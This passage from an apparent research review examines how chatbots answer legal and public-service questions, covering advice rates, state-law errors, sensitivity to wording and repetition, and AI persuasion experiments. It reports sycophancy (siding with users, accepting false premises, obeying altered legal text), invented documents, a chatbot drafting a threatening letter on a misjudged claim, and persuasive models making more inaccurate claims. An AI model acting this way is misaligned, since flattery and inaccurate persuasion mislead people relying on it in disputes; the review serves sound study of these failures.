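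Overall, 58.4% of the responses contained legal advice. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave significantly more advice than older ones. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic removed legal advice from the hazards listed in its constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. But this change may not explain the whole difference, because Fable 5 was the top paid model and Haiku 4.5 was the free default.

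The 58.4% is not an error rate, because it counts sound advice against the chatbot but does not count false general statements about the law. It also weights a small 2023 model the same as the one behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's models averaged 76.1%, which is probably closer to what most users get today.

These rates are also approximate, because a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, classified the responses. On 102 responses that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, its agreement with each of them was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 between the two researchers.

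Someone who describes a dispute to a current chatbot will usually get a verdict on it, not just an explanation of the law. Including the user's state made advice more likely in 21 of the 23 models, by a median of 4.4 points. That is awkward for users, who need to name their state to get a useful answer about state law.

Most responses (81.0%) suggested consulting a lawyer or a legal aid organisation, and 61.5% firmly recommended it. The suggestion became less common as the conversation went on, with a median drop of 12.6 percentage points between the first reply and the second. Escher and colleagues also report that newer models refer people to lawyers less often, but that trend was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

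### What four attorneys thought of the advice

The evidence on quality is much more limited. Four attorneys (one in immigration, one in foreclosure and two in personal injury) each read ten conversations, so together they read at most 40 of the 8,970 that the researchers generated. They answered open-ended questions about whether the chatbot had the law right and whether its service met professional standards. They did not score the chatbot's answers, so this part of the study gives no error rate.

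Their most common complaint was that chatbots did not ask for the facts a lawyer would need. One personal injury attorney noted that neither Claude Haiku 4.5 nor an older DeepSeek model asked car accident victims about neurological injuries. In the attorney's experience, clients "just focus on broken bones" and a lawyer has to draw out the rest.

On foreclosure, users asked how to stop a sheriff's sale of their home, and several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, suggested legal steps that would stop it, such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure attorney did not dispute that these would work, but said a lawyer would first find out whether the homeowners could afford to keep the house, whether they qualified for an alternative to foreclosure, and whether a delay would give them time to sell at a better price. A chatbot can therefore read the law correctly here and still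 give bad advice because the user asked the wrong question.

Other problems were closer to plain error. The immigration attorney warned that some models gave incomplete lists of the forms needed to adjust a person's status, so the authorities might reject the application or deny it later. Llama 4 Scout's advice included threatening an insurer with a complaint to the state's Department of Insurance. A reviewer pointed out that attorneys can't do that and that it "may be considered extortion". A DeepSeek model from 2023 gave users instructions to submit documents that do not exist. Newer models make this kind of mistake less often.

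The attorneys also liked some parts of the conversations, such as encouragement to seek help and lists of resources. But their review was not blind, since they saw the researchers' labels beside each conversation, and they had no answers from human lawyers for comparison. The Vals comparison described above suggests that such answers would have had gaps too. Nobody compared the advice with what these users would otherwise have had, which in many cases is no advice.

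### Rules that change at the state line

Since the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, each state has set its own rules on abortion, and several have changed them more than once. Ro Encarnación, Christen Hammock Jones and Danaé Metaxa audited chatbots on these laws in *Auditing LLM Responses in a Complex Policy Landscape* (2026). Escher and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that chatbots are unreliable at determining whether a person is eligible for an abortion under different states' laws. In *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, Encarnación and Metaxa warn that the growing use of language models risks spreading inaccurate or outdated information about these laws. Someone who gets a wrong answer could miss the chance to have a legal abortion, since that option can expire within weeks.

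Voting rules also differ by state, and error rates are available for the products themselves. McQue (2026), in the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a study by the Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, carried out before the US midterm elections. The researchers put real voters' questions to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or skipping a required step.

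Error rates for individual products varied widely around the average. Claude was wrong on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged an error rate of about 7%. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Even so, when someone cites an AI answer in an argument about election rules, it helps to know which product they used.

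A chatbot that answers from memory may also give a real figure from the wrong state. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) tested two models on recalling state policy figures, and Claude gave another state's value in 12.7% of its responses and GPT in 19.9%. Some of these matches may be coincidences, because the same number often appears elsewhere in the right state's records.

An answer can also leave out state law. In Texas, section 47.02 of the Penal Code makes it a misdemeanor to bet on the result of an election. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, tested how well chatbots account for such restrictions and found that all the leading providers' chatbots responded with direct links to markets where users could bet. The links don't misstate any law, but a user could still come away believing that no law restricted the bet.

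Georgia Appleseed's *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using* describes the same weakness in answers about school law. The nonprofit, which gives families free legal help, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini four detailed questions about a long suspension, a foster child's enrolment, special education and a disciplinary tribunal. A staff attorney, an advocate and an AI model then scored the 12 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Claude averaged 31.27 out of 40 points, Gemini 28.79 and ChatGPT 26.81.

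That ranking means little with only four answers per chatbot, but the pattern of errors is more informative. All three chatbots handled the federal statutes reasonably well but rarely cited Georgia's own, and one missed a state law on how a foster parent could enrol his child in a new school. An impressive exception was a model that correctly cited a Georgia bill on foster care enrolment within weeks of its passage, while it was still awaiting the governor's signature.

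Individual raters flagged five of the 12 answers as potentially harmful, meaning that a parent who followed them could miss a deadline, waive a right or weaken her position. Three of the five came from ChatGPT. A flag from one rater is weaker evidence than agreement among all three, and one of the raters was a language model. Georgia Appleseed also has an interest in the result, since it offers parents its own chatbot, Seedmore, and took the test questions from conversations with Seedmore.

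The test grew out of a case in which an elementary school suspended a boy for ten days for fighting and his mother asked ChatGPT for help. The chatbot concluded from her description that he showed signs of ADHD, that the school should have tested him for a disability, and that the school had probably broken federal law. It then drafted a letter threatening legal action. But she had never asked for an evaluation, and nothing she had described suggested a disability obvious enough to require the school to act. The statute cited in the letter, the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, is real and protects children in some suspensions, but it did not fit the facts of this case. She called Georgia Appleseed instead of sending the letter, and her son was back in school the following week.

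### Public services and an official chatbot

The largest of these tests is British. The Open Data Institute, a nonprofit that promotes the use of public data, and its collaborators generated more than 22,000 questions like those citizens ask about public services, such as how to apply for Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit. They put the questions to models including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash, ChatGPT-4o and smaller ones that anyone can download, then compared the answers with gov.uk, the government's website.

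The institute's announcement gives no overall error rate but describes the models as generally accurate, with a long tail of badly wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, got the conditions for Guardian's Allowance wrong. The benefit is for people bringing up a child whose parents have died, but the model's answer was that the child had to have died. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate. Qwen3-32B directed a pregnant woman in Scotland to a grant that is not available there. The same model gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines which return it has to file and when.

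All of these examples come from small models, and most people use larger ones, but the institute found that smaller models often did about as well. It also found that models became less accurate when the researchers made them answer more concisely. People who quote a chatbot in an argument usually want a short answer, so this loss of accuracy may matter more to them than the choice of model.

Like the official tables behind LaborBench, gov.uk only summarizes the rules, so an answer that differs from it is not always wrong.

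A government's chatbot can also misstate the government's rules. In October 2023, New York City launched the MyCity chatbot, which used Microsoft's AI software and the city's web pages to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024, The Markup, a news site that covers technology, reported that the chatbot was wrongly telling businesses that the law let landlords refuse tenants with housing vouchers, employers take a cut of their workers' tips, and restaurants refuse cash.

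City law bars landlords from rejecting tenants because they pay with a voucher, with narrow exceptions. State labor law forbids employers from taking workers' tips, and since 2020 a city law has required shops and restaurants to accept cash. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, and the mayor, Eric Adams, defended it as a pilot that would improve. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down to save money.

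The reporters were looking for failures, so their examples can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot was right. But the case is a warning about trusting a posted reading because of its source, which is one of the signals people use. A landlord who quoted this chatbot in a dispute with a tenant would have been quoting the city government's own website.

### The app and the model behind it

Escher and colleagues queried the six current models through the companies' APIs. They acknowledge that this method cannot measure how often real users receive unsafe advice. They argue that it still suits their purpose because an unsafe answer through the API shows that the company has not built enough protection into the model itself. The difference between the app and the API matters more when measuring accuracy.

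For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the website, five times each, between March and May 2026. The questions came from nine standard tests of reasoning, knowledge, social bias and sycophancy, none of which was a legal test. The API versions scored 3.4 points higher on average and were more consistent. Two answers to the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time on the websites.

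All seven systems scored 1.9 to 4.6 points lower on the website, but the gap varied widely between tests. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on the website in a test of common-sense reasoning, while GPT-5.3 Instant scored slightly higher there in a test of social bias. The systems' ranking on one route only moderately predicted their ranking on the other.

The largest gap was in sycophancy. The researchers took posts in which people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and paired each with a version that reversed who was at fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer of both versions 28.4 points more often through the website than through the API. People who want to know who is right in a dispute are asking much the same kind of question.

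It is unclear why the website and the API perform differently. A company puts hidden instructions ahead of the user's message in its app, so Wang and colleagues added the publicly circulated versions of these instructions to the API. This made the API about as inconsistent as the website but barely changed the gap in accuracy. They could not confirm that the website and the API used exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from the company serving different versions.

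The gap could be reversed for legal questions. Wang and colleagues turned off web search wherever they could so that it wouldn't affect the comparison, but most people leave it on, and the models did far worse on Legal Research Bench without research tools. Whether the app searches before answering a legal question probably matters far more than a difference of three or four points.

### The facts that people leave out

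Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, measured how much lay people leave out when they describe a dispute. They gave 16 Chinese undergraduates, eight of them law students, two minutes to read the facts and claims of a real civil case. Taking the role of the plaintiff, the students then described the case from memory to a legal assistant and asked whether the court would support their claims. Those without legal training included 68.1% of the details that experts had marked as key to the dispute, while the law students included 86.6%. The two groups wrote accounts of similar length, so the law students seem to have been better at choosing what to include.

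The sample was only sixteen students, and they described a stranger's case from memory. Real plaintiffs know their facts better, but they also have a reason to leave out the ones that hurt them, which this design could not capture. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 68.1%.

The chatbots' handling of incomplete accounts is more worrying. When Zhang and colleagues gave three advanced models descriptions that lacked essential details, only 4.2% to 7.3% of the responses mentioned the gap. Between 34.4% and 41.3% predicted the verdict anyway, and another 19.7% to 32.0% gave general advice without mentioning how the missing details might change the outcome.

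The researchers then built a larger test from 432 Chinese court judgments, each with a complete and an incomplete version of the plaintiff's conversation with a lawyer. This time they prompted ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to ask for more information if needed. Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling complete accounts from incomplete ones, with an average F1 of 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5. When the researchers required the models to ask a question, Claude Opus 5 asked at least one useful one within two attempts in 74% of the incomplete cases.

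Asking questions improved the models' predictions of how the court had ruled, but their scores were still 24% lower, in relative terms, than when they had the full account from the start. In these tests another language model played the plaintiff and answered from a list of the facts, whereas a real person may not know the answer or may not see why the question matters.

People who read the chatbot's answer are very unlikely to notice this kind of omission. In the appeal deadline example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, a user who forgets to mention that the opponent is a federal agency would be told that the deadline is 30 days, with a real rule to support it. Readers could check the citation and the wording of the rule and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the question, which people who post a chatbot's answer often leave out.

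## Asking again and asking differently: how stable the readings are

Readers of a posted chatbot answer rarely see how the poster got it. The poster chose the wording of the question, and may have asked it several times and kept the answer that suited them. This matters when the chatbot's reading of a law changes with the wording or between attempts, because the posted answer then depends partly on how the poster asked and how many times they tried.

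Much of the research on how stable chatbot readings are comes from a debate among American lawyers over the narrower practice of asking chatbots what ordinary words mean.

### Judges who asked a chatbot

When a statute or contract leaves a word undefined, US courts usually apply its ordinary meaning, as a typical speaker would understand it. Judges have long relied on dictionaries and their own intuition to determine that meaning. In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta also tried ChatGPT.

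The case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, involved a contractor whose insurance covered "landscaping". He had installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard, and the family sued him after their daughter hurt herself on it. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) recounts that Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". ChatGPT defined it as altering the visible features of an area of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and gave examples such as planting trees and installing paths, fences and water features. The answer does not mention trampolines but is broad enough to include installing one.

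Newsom published the exchange in a concurring opinion, which gives a judge's separate reasons for agreeing with the outcome, so it did not decide the case. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked several models about the phrase "physically restrained". The question was whether a robber physically restrains people by threatening them with a gun.

He argued that the models learn from an enormous range of everyday writing, cost almost nothing to use and are available to anyone, while judges rarely explain why they prefer one dictionary's definition to another's. He also warned that the models can make things up and that they miss speech that never reaches the internet. When he asked for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", ChatGPT described the sled and left out the regional meaning, a knitted hat. He worried that lawyers and judges would hunt for a prompt that gave the answer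 they wanted, and recommended that anyone who uses a chatbot in this way disclose the questions and the answers.

*Ross v. United States* (2025) was about common knowledge, not the meaning of a word. The District of Columbia's highest local court overturned an animal cruelty conviction over a dog left in a hot car. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented and cited ChatGPT's answer about the risk to the dog to support his view that ordinary people would recognise the danger. Another judge wrote separately about the risks of using such tools in court.

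Newsom's wording shows how a question can shape the answer even without any randomness in the model's output. Asking for "the" ordinary meaning assumes there is only one. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that a model will often settle on a single meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones, and that people tend to treat its confident prose as final. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a shed "is" a structure under a zoning rule could likewise get one of several legitimate readings and take it as settled.

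### The dispute over generative interpretation

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made the main case for the practice in *Generative Interpretation* (2023). In one of their examples, a fertilizer company's burglary insurance required visible marks made by tools, and the insurer refused to pay because the burglars had left only tire marks. A judge who relies on intuition in such a case is likely to overestimate how many people share it, a tendency psychologists call false consensus bias. A survey would be better evidence, but courts seldom have the time or money for one. Arbel and Hoffman argued that a language model is a cheap substitute and already good enough for many cases.

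Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein disagree on two grounds in *Generative Misinterpretation*. The first is a "reliability gap". They went back to the proponents' examples, including Newsom's landscaping query, and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt could change the output, often enough to alter the outcome of the case. They compare the method to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

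Their second objection, the "epistemic gap", would remain even if every answer were perfectly stable. A large, careful survey of breakfast-cereal buyers could produce a very consistent estimate of the sun's surface temperature, but it would measure shoppers' beliefs. Similarly, a model's consistent answer about a word may not match how people use it.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026) replied in *Generative Gap Filling* with an experiment whose questions have right answers. They took real contracts, hid a clause the parties had negotiated, described a dispute the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose among four versions of what the parties had agreed. Lay readers were right 55% of the time, practising lawyers and judges 59%, and six language models 88%. On 119 more contracts, most filed in 2026, the models were right 87% of the time.

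This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can check a model's interpretations, at least for contracts. But much of the models' success came from knowing what such contracts usually say, and they still got 68% right without the contract. They were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal default, and 60% of the time when it didn't. Arbel and Hoffman call this last comparison suggestive, because a model sorted the clauses. It is still a reason for caution with statutes, since many disputes concern an exception to the usual rule.

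Evidence is mixed on whether chatbots judge what is reasonable as people do. Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models, like ordinary people, judge carelessness more by what others do than by economic efficiency, although the effects were sometimes larger or smaller than in people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' answers with people's on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The two sets of answers tended to align, but the models' answers varied less and appeared to favour governments and corporations more. Agreement among several chatbots is therefore weaker evidence of a common understanding than agreement among the same number of people.

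### One question in nine wordings

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, ran the broadest test of whether wording matters. They asked GPT-4 and 14 models that anyone can download about 138 short scenarios, putting the question in nine ways for each. The scenarios were based on real insurance policies, and each included a claim that the policy might or might not cover. An earlier survey had collected answers to the same scenarios from 1,338 Americans, about 30 per scenario.

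The nine wordings are different ways of asking for the same verdict. In the landscaping scenario, for example, the question might be whether John is covered, whether he is not covered, or whether the model disagrees with the statement that he is covered. A model that understood the scenario and the question would give the same verdict every time. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict under all nine wordings.

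The percentages below show how often each wording produced an answer that differed from the model's majority verdict on the scenario. Each is the count of such answers divided by 2,070.

| Wording of the question | Answers against the model's own majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | 24% |
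| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

People would rarely use the worst wordings, and some of those would confuse a human reader too. Models of this generation had well-known trouble with negation, so the figure of only nine in 2,070 exaggerates the risk for somebody who asks a plain question. But even without the four worst wordings, the models gave the same verdict every time on only about a third of the combinations. GPT-4, whose verdicts came closest to people's, gave the same verdict under all five remaining wordings in 92 of the 138 scenarios. In the other third, an ordinary change of phrasing could reverse the answer.

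Three of the smaller models gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question, regardless of the facts. A large Llama model's rate of "covered" verdicts shifted by 46 percentage points when the statement it was asked whether it agreed with changed from "John is covered" to its opposite.

The researchers compared the models with people using R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a model's answers account for. GPT-4 did best, with an R² of 0.60 on the plain yes-or-no question, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.52. No smaller model passed 0.5 under any wording. With the cut-off between yes and no chosen in hindsight, GPT-4 predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time.

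Some of the misses were large. In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

Whether 83% is good depends on what it is compared with. Purushothama and colleagues argue that an error rate of one in six defeats the purpose of such a tool. They also report a study by Eric Martínez in which GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of items from decided US cases. Martínez compared this with how often judges' readings differ from the public's, and concluded that models can match the public's consensus at least as well as courts do.

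The experiment shows little about how well current chatbots perform in absolute terms. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and most of the other models from 2024. None worked through the problem before answering, and the researchers read the verdict from the first word of the response. They accept that their results may understate what models can do. The scenarios also concern insurance policies, not statutes.

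### Two thousand paraphrases

The law professor Jonathan Choi tested ordinary rewording on a larger scale. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's first paper, then measured how the probabilities that models gave to the two possible answers changed. Every kind of model he tried was considerably sensitive to phrasing, and the models disagreed substantially with one another. Some of the paraphrases changed more than the wording, since a model wrote them.

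But a shift in probability does not always change the verdict. Arbel and Hoffman used Choi's figures for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to estimate how often it would in five disputes. They estimate that the verdict flipped on at most 1.8% of the paraphrases in one dispute, at most 3.0% in another, 2% to 9% in a third, and 28% to 52% and 31% to 47% in the other two.

They have a stake in the result, since Choi was criticising their method, but they concede from their own recount that two of the five verdicts came close to a coin flip. The recount also shows that stability varies widely between questions. If 3% of wordings produced the opposite verdict, a disputant who reworded the question at random would need about 23 attempts for an even chance of getting it, but only two if 30% did. All five disputes came from hard appellate cases, so unstable verdicts may be less common for everyday questions,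 though people seldom argue about questions with obvious answers.

Arbel and Hoffman also point out that people disagree. On questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich, the typical person in Choi's data was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer, and the three models he tested were 19.7 to 24.1 points away. This is a fair reply to the charge that models are unusually erratic, but it matters less in a public argument. Nobody can ask the same lawyer for 2,000 opinions, but anyone can ask a chatbot again in seconds, and the post won't show that they did.

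### Repeating the identical question

Models can change their answers even when the question stays the same. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave commercial models summaries of legal disputes and asked which side should win, repeating the question word for word. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, to zero. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that some models were still inconsistent on up to 50% of the questions.

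Newer models give more stable readings, at least when they reason before answering. Dawson Petersen, Purushothama and Nathan Schneider repeated the insurance experiment with GPT-5 in 2026, using fewer wordings and new human answers. They found GPT-5 with reasoning relatively robust to changes in the question, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. In the terms of Grimmelmann and colleagues, the reliability gap narrowed but the epistemic gap remained. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so it is no longer current either.

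Arbel and Hoffman tested 2026 models on 145 contracts, asking in one session whether the first party should win and in another whether the second should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. Otherwise, the outcome depended on which side the question named.

Models can also be steadier than people when irrelevant facts change. In *Judge AI* (2026), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran used language models to repeat an experiment on federal judges that varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy seems to have influenced the judges, though they avoided mentioning it. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges. Newer models nearly always upheld the decision when precedent supported it, whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, but varied more when precedent favored reversal.

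### When the user says which answer they want

Posters in a dispute usually have a side, and their questions often reveal it. To measure how this affects a chatbot's answers, researchers ask a question neutrally, then ask it again after the user has stated a false belief, and count the answers that change. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) separates three outcomes: a correct answer becomes wrong, an "uncertain" becomes wrong, or a correct answer becomes "uncertain". In the third case, the user's statement has led the model to drop a correct answer, even though the model hasn't agreed with the false belief.

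Measured effects vary with how hard the user pushes. In the insurance experiment, a mild invitation to agree ("do you agree that John is covered?" instead of "is John covered?") raised the share of answers that went against the model's own majority answer from 9% to 24%. After the vague objection in the AI Act benchmark, GPT-5.5 with web search got only about five fewer questions right.

A direct instruction has a much stronger effect. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested how models respond when users ask them to prove false mathematical statements. To check whether the models believed the statements, the researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each one, and it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. An attempted proof was therefore no evidence that the statement was true. The legal equivalent is a prompt such as "Write an argument that the council broke the Open Meetings Act",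 and a poster can present the result as if it were the answer to a question.

In legal consultations the influence is harder to see because the user tells a story rather than stating a proposition. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models in multi-message consultations, found that models can start from a client's understanding of the law, then use real legal knowledge to support it or invent support for it. The answer looks professional, and nothing in it shows that the premise came from the client. Earlier research on questions about US court cases also found that models readily accept false premises.

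A user can also misdescribe the law by pasting in the wrong text. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how EU laws repeal, correct, complete or extend one another. They gave models the relevant documents, then altered passages by changing an effective date, moving the limits of an exception or reversing which provision takes priority. The altered passages never stated a wrong answer outright, and the instructions let the models disregard anything that looked misleading.

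The models tended to rely on the altered text even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training, and they handled misleading sources worse in law than in medicine. Larger models were more easily misled, possibly because they follow instructions more closely. The models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, included Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. The experiment resembles a user pasting a superseded version of Article 113 into a chatbot and asking when the high-risk duties start.

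It is unclear whether newer models resist pressure better. Reasoning seems to have made them less sensitive to the form of a question, and GPT-5.5 mostly kept its answers when faced with a vague objection. But Molfetta and colleagues found that greater scale made misleading sources more influential, and a model that can follow instructions can also follow one-sided ones.

### What a selected answer is worth

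Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, on true and false claims alike. Someone in an argument asks it about a claim five times and posts one favourable answer without mentioning the others. If the claim is false and the errors are independent, the chance that all five answers reject it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the person gets at least one favourable answer 41% of the time. If the claim is true, they almost always get one. By Bayes' rule, a reader who began at even odds should believe the claim with a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.41), or about 71%. If the person had asked only once, a favourable answer would justify 90%.

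This result depends on each answer being independent of the others. If the chatbot gives the same answer every time, asking five times is the same as asking once, and the figure stays at 90%. Some errors are that stable. For one of Arbel and Hoffman's contracts, a follow-up question was what price a supplier could charge for leftover bottles. Of the 84 model runs that answered the main question correctly, none got the follow-up right, and 81 chose the same wrong option.

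Most chatbots are probably somewhere in between. If a chatbot with a 10% error rate is always wrong on 5% of questions and occasionally errs at random on the rest, at least one of five attempts will support a false claim about 28% of the time, and the reader should end up about 78% confident in the claim.

In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the leading question drew a yes to 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones. A yes to that single question left the reader 70% confident that the claim was true, about the same as with five neutral questions. Asking a leading question repeatedly lowers that confidence further.

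| Times asked | False claim finds support, neutral wording | Reader should believe | False claim finds support, loaded wording | Reader should believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 19% | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| 3 | 27% | 79% | 78% | 56% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% | 92% | 52% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% | 99% | 50% |

The table assumes independent errors and a reader who starts at even odds. After five loaded questions, the posted answer is almost no evidence for the claim, because a disputant would have found a supporting answer whether or not the claim was true. If loaded wording produces the same answer every time, more attempts don't help the disputant, and the reader should stay at 70%. A reader who gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand should go to 21% if the posted answer was selected from five answers to neutral questions, compared with 50% if it was not selected.

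Readers usually don't know whether a poster asked the chatbot once or asked repeatedly and chose an answer. If they think one poster in four asks five times and chooses, and the rest ask once, they should be about 84% confident that the posted reading is right. Suspicion should therefore lower their confidence only modestly on questions where the chatbot is usually right. On the disputes where GPT-4.1's verdict flipped on a third or more of the paraphrases, two or three attempts would produce an answer for either side, and the law is least settled on these questions.

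Newsom's recommendation to publish every question and answer would solve much of this, since readers could see the selection. When these aren't published, a reader can ask the question again in neutral words. If errors are independent, a second answer that agrees should raise the reader's confidence from 71% to about 96%, and one that disagrees should lower it to about 21%. Asking the same question from the other side's position, as Arbel and Hoffman did, also shows whether the chatbot was following the question's wording. Neither check would have caught the error about the bottles, which the models repeated almost every time.

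## Experiments on persuasion: how far AI arguments move beliefs

People who read a chatbot's posted answer usually can't tell whether it came from one neutral question or five loaded ones, but most will form a view of the claim anyway. Almost all the large experiments on how far AI arguments move people's views concern politics or conspiracy theories, not law, so only some of their findings apply to a chatbot's reading of a statute.

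### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, read a message or chat with an AI, and rate the statement again. A control group does the same but reads a neutral text or chats about an unrelated subject. The persuasive effect is how much further the first group moves on average.

Researchers need a control group because ratings change on their own. If they recruit only people who rate a belief above 50, some of those people will have given an unusually high rating that day and will give a lower one next time, whatever they read in between. Without a control group, researchers would mistake this drop for persuasion.

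A 12-point effect on an agreement scale means the average answer moved 12 points along the scale, but on a yes-or-no question it means 12 more people in every hundred chose the side being argued for. Other papers report effects in standard deviations, which compare them with the usual spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

Opinions about policy have no answer key, so experiments on them can't measure discrimination between right and wrong claims.

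### Nine minutes with a persuasive chatbot

The largest experiments come from a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the model to persuade the participant to adopt a set position, using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

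The average version of the chatbot moved people by 9.4 points. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved them by 11.8. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values moved people less than that plain instruction did. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many commentators fear most, added less than half a point on average.

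To find out why facts worked, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The estimated correlation was strong but imprecise, averaging 0.76 with an uncertainty interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

People who see a chatbot answer quoted in an argument only read it, so the comparison between conversation and static text is especially relevant here. Some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking with the chatbot. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than messages with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, which implies that messages moved beliefs by about 7 points and conversations by a little over 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

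Static text doesn't always persuade, though. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive issues, such as whether to expand the Supreme Court. GPT-4 texts personalised to each reader changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. A small model the researchers trained on persuasive arguments did 0.3 standard deviations better than the same model without that training.

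### Why the most persuasive settings were less accurate

Across the three experiments behind the 9.4-point average, the models made 466,769 checkable claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the threshold Hackenburg and colleagues used to count a claim as accurate. Professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of the claims, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84, so they largely agreed on which claims were more accurate. But the correlation can't show whether GPT-4o's scores were too high overall, and a claim that scored 55 is hardly safe to repeat, even though it counted as accurate.

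Accuracy fell in the settings that persuaded best. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. This made it more persuasive, because persuasion rose with the number of claims, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5 showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

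In the combination of settings estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. Across all settings, it averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, and 16.0% were inaccurate. A person talking to the most persuasive version would therefore hear about 15 accurate claims instead of 5, but also six or seven inaccurate ones instead of one.

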